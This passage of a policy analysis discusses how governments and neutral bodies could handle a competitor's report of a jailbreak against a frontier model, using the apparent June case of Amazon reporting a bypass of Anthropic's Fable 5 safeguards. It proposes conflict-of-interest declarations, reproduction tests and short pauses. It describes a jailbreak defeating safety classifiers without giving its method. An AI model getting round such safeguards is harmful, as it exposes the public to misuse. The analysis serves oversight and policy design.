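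The finder's identity affects only the discoverability score in Anthropic's draft severity scale, where a technique can score zero if "a trusted reporter" keeps it confidential. Anthropic does not define "trusted", and an investor with a good relationship with the company might qualify more easily than a stranger.

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep emergency response to incidents separate from both voluntary sharing and formal reporting. It thinks early warning signs, which would probably include an unused jailbreak, belong mostly in the voluntary channel. It also warns that rushed deadlines produce unreliable reports and that an institution able to receive reports may still be unable to act on them. The second warning applies to June, when the government had a report and a legal power but no agreed steps for getting from one to the other.

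The Forum limits how members may use shared information, which reduces the opportunities to misuse a rival's jailbreak, but its brief contains no rule about the interests of the member that found the jailbreak. The rating system the Forum proposed in November, which Ferreira described, grades the jailbreak without assessing the finder.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the general pace of frontier AI. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They are the most relevant element here because they could try a disputed jailbreak on the real system within hours. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, but evaluators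 in a voluntary arrangement would face the same pressure as other invited testers to stay on good terms with their host.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* criticises the "informal, back-channel talks" through which officials heard about Fable 5. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, would require independent tests of any model the US government buys or deploys. Developers that submitted to testing and dealt with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also wants standard tests and a rule that only verified users can reach advanced biological capabilities. It would probably gain work from these proposals. It concedes that they do not settle who may declare a model dangerous or what should happen next.

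A clearinghouse needs standard tests to grade against. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest BioTIER, a set of tests that SecureBio built. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that the tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests while still answering safe ones. But there is still no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research centre GovAI.

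Barton-Cooper and Gleave also name the group Guidelight among those whose proposals overlap with theirs.

### A declaration of interests

SecureBio assesses models under AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum that could serve as a template. It discloses whether anyone paid for the work and never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio cuts something, it states whether the cut affects the conclusions.

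A cloud partner could not meet all of these conditions, because the value of its investment may depend on what it finds, but it could still disclose the investment. A disclosure rule would have required Amazon in June to list all its ties to Anthropic, its own Nova models, its investment in OpenAI and its government customers. A useful form would also have the finder state who requested the test and who else already knew the result. Amazon's answers could have settled whether officials had asked it to test Fable 5.

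Existing reporting systems do not seem to give much weight to a finder's financial interests. Longpre and colleagues' overview of 12 systems covered anonymity, scope and public disclosure but had no entry for financial interests.

A compulsory declaration could deter people from reporting, especially an employee who wants to stay anonymous, so it would be better to require one only from organisations. An individual could tell a coordinator about a conflict in confidence, and the coordinator could disclose that a conflict exists without identifying anyone.

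Officials might also dismiss a true finding once they saw the finder's interests. MedSec stood to profit if St. Jude's shares fell, but the pacemakers did have dangerous flaws. A declaration of interests should therefore affect which parts of a finding officials check and how carefully, but not whether they read it.

### Separate security staff

A partner could also keep its security researchers apart from the people who manage its investments and lobby governments. The researchers would write the report and judge the severity of the failure before anyone on the business side saw the report. They would also decide when it was ready to send.

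OpenAI has part of this arrangement for flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, a security engineer other than the finder reviews each report, and a security programme manager keeps the records and deals with the software's maker. The review is meant to ensure accuracy, but the reviewer could also notice when a colleague had exaggerated. Google's Project Zero goes further by withholding unpublished reports from most of the company.

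The obvious weakness of an internal barrier is that the chief executive is responsible for the investments, the lobbying and the security team. No such barrier could have stopped Andy Jassy from knowing about Amazon's stake when he spoke to Scott Bessent. Banning such calls would be a mistake, because in an emergency an executive may be the only person who can reach a minister quickly. A more practical rule would require executives to record the time of the call and pass on the security team's written report unchanged, so that officials and the developer discuss the same text.

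Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company followed these rules, but records of who saw a report and when would at least give an auditor something to examine after a dispute.

### Equal tests of rival models

A rule could require a finder that sells its own model to try the same technique on that model and on several competitors' models, and to report how many attempts succeeded. The published accounts of the June tests, by Amazon's researchers and later by Anthropic, mention no test of Amazon's own model, Nova.

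If Nova had done everything in the report when asked plainly, the finding would have been a weak reason to single out Anthropic, though it might still have supported the general warning about frontier models that Jassy reportedly gave. If Nova and the other models had failed to do those things, Amazon's case against Fable 5 would have been stronger.

Comparisons of this kind are practical, at least for specialists, as FAR.AI showed with the tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

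But a company has little reason to try hard to break its own product, and testing a competitor's may violate the competitor's terms. It would be safer for the finder to hand the technique to a neutral body, which would run the comparison on all the models, including the finder's. An independent researcher with nothing to sell should not have to pay for extra tests.

### Reproduction before an order

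The most important safeguard against a biased report is for someone other than the finder to repeat the test before a government restricts the model. But waiting could be disastrous in an emergency. If criminals are already using a jailbreak against hospitals, officials should not leave the model online for three days while a laboratory writes up its results.

A short pause that expires automatically would deal with much of this problem. Suppose that leaving a dangerous jailbreak open during testing would do as much harm as losing the model for 190 days. A shutdown that would last 19 days even if the finding proved harmless is then worthwhile only if the chance of real danger exceeds one in 11. A three-day pause is worthwhile if the chance exceeds about one in 64. The figure of 190 is arbitrary, but whatever the harm, officials can justify a short pause on much weaker evidence than a long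 one.

If proof that a bypass works were enough to trigger a pause, a competitor could abuse the rule by saving a jailbreak for the week of a rival's launch. Officials should therefore require more, such as evidence that attackers are using the bypass, or a quick test in which it produces something that other available tools cannot.

The neutral body would also need enough people and computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies dependence on such resources as a weakness in a related proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing and tools.

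An understaffed agency would cause similar trouble after a jailbreak report. A dangerous model might return untested if the pause ended at the deadline, but the developer would suffer for the agency's backlog if the pause continued. The pause should probably end by default unless officials renew it with written reasons, because they would have little incentive to hurry if it continued automatically.

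Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to punish a tester, but the fund would still depend on the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private market. Government assessors would suit routine tests, but in a dispute between a developer and the government, they would work for one of the parties.

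### A right of reply

The developer would receive the full written report and have a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, to say whether it can reproduce the result, how serious it thinks the result is, and what it will do and by when. Officials would have to read this response before imposing anything longer than the short pause.

Two days before the June order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted compulsory testing for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also supports giving the government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In its accompanying legislative framework, Anthropic asked for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against excessive official discretion. Those safeguards would benefit Anthropic, but they would also benefit any other developer reported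 by a competitor.

A developer could use its reply to play down the finding or to gain time. The deadline should therefore stay the same whether or not the developer replies, and a law could penalise knowingly false replies.

A reply is also of limited use if nobody knows the standard. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued in June that the administration had in effect created a licensing system whose requirements even officials did not know. The system became more organised over the summer, but *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* still calls it "ad-hoc" and notes that it uses classified benchmarks to decide which models it covers. A developer can hardly show that a jailbreak falls below a threshold it is not allowed to see. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the level of risk that justifies each response.

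### Who writes the rules

Large AI companies have written many of the current proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's September plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November outline met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

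Complicated rules for finders could also favour big companies. Amazon can afford lawyers to complete a declaration and engineers to test several models, but a small testing firm may decide that reporting is not worth the trouble. The duties should therefore grow with the finder's financial interest. A researcher with no financial interest would have almost nothing to fill in.

Companies still have to help write the rules, because they know how their safeguards work and which tests are feasible. But they have less reason to volunteer rules about conflicts of interest, which would expose their own investments and contracts. It would be better for a legislature or an independent standards body to write those rules, with the companies free to comment.

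### The June report under a combined procedure

The exercise below is original to this reference, and nobody has adopted the procedure. It assumes that Amazon finished its report at noon on Thursday 11 June. It also assumes a neutral body with CERT/CC's independence and CAISI's access to models, although no such body existed then.

| Assumed time (US Eastern) | Combined procedure | What happened in June |
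|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, noon | Amazon's security staff send the same report and declaration of interests to Anthropic and the neutral body | Amazon told Anthropic first, at a time nobody has made public |
| Thursday, 2 pm | The neutral body passes the report to officials | Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent that day, and Amazon shared the report that night |
| Friday 12 June, noon | The neutral body has repeated the tests on Fable 5, Nova and other models, and Anthropic's written reply is due | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes at 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source |
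| Friday, 6 pm | Officials decide whether to order a pause of up to three days | Lutnick's letter had arrived at 5:21 pm, with no end date |
| Sunday 14 June, 6 pm | The neutral body finishes tests on harder code | Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington |
| Monday 15 June, 6 pm | Officials choose a lasting response, and any pause ends unless they renew it | Both models were offline and talks continued |

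By Friday noon, the neutral body would probably have confirmed that the technique worked. If Anthropic's later tests were accurate, the body would also have found that weaker models could do the same tasks. Officials would then have had little evidence of an emergency. Some might still have wanted a pause in case the technique worked on harder code, so Fable 5 could have gone offline on Friday night, as it did.

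The larger difference would have come on Monday. If the harder tests had shown no extra capability, Fable 5 could have returned about 16 days earlier, and Anthropic could have improved its classifier while customers used the model. If they had shown that the technique released Mythos-level abilities, officials would have had good grounds to keep Fable 5 offline or limit it to verified users. The shutdown might then have lasted longer than 19 days, because the new safeguards would also have had to pass the harder tests.

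A mixed result is also quite likely. Fable 5 might have found one flaw in twenty that the other models missed, and experts could disagree about whether that justified a shutdown. Officials would still have to make that decision, but the procedure would give them better evidence for it.

Mythos 5 might have stayed online in every scenario. Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the trusted organisations using Mythos 5 already had the abilities those safeguards were meant to restrict. Officials would have needed a separate reason to withdraw Mythos 5 as well, such as their suspicions about SK Telecom.

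The procedure would have changed little if officials had mainly wanted time to protect government systems, or had already lost trust in Anthropic. Commerce could still have sent its letter on Friday unless Congress had made the procedure binding. The declaration of interests might not have changed the decision either, because Amazon's investment in Anthropic was already public and made Amazon's warning look more sincere.

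Even then, the written reports and replies would have shown when Amazon told Anthropic, what evidence officials had on Friday, and whether Amodei refused to fix the problem.
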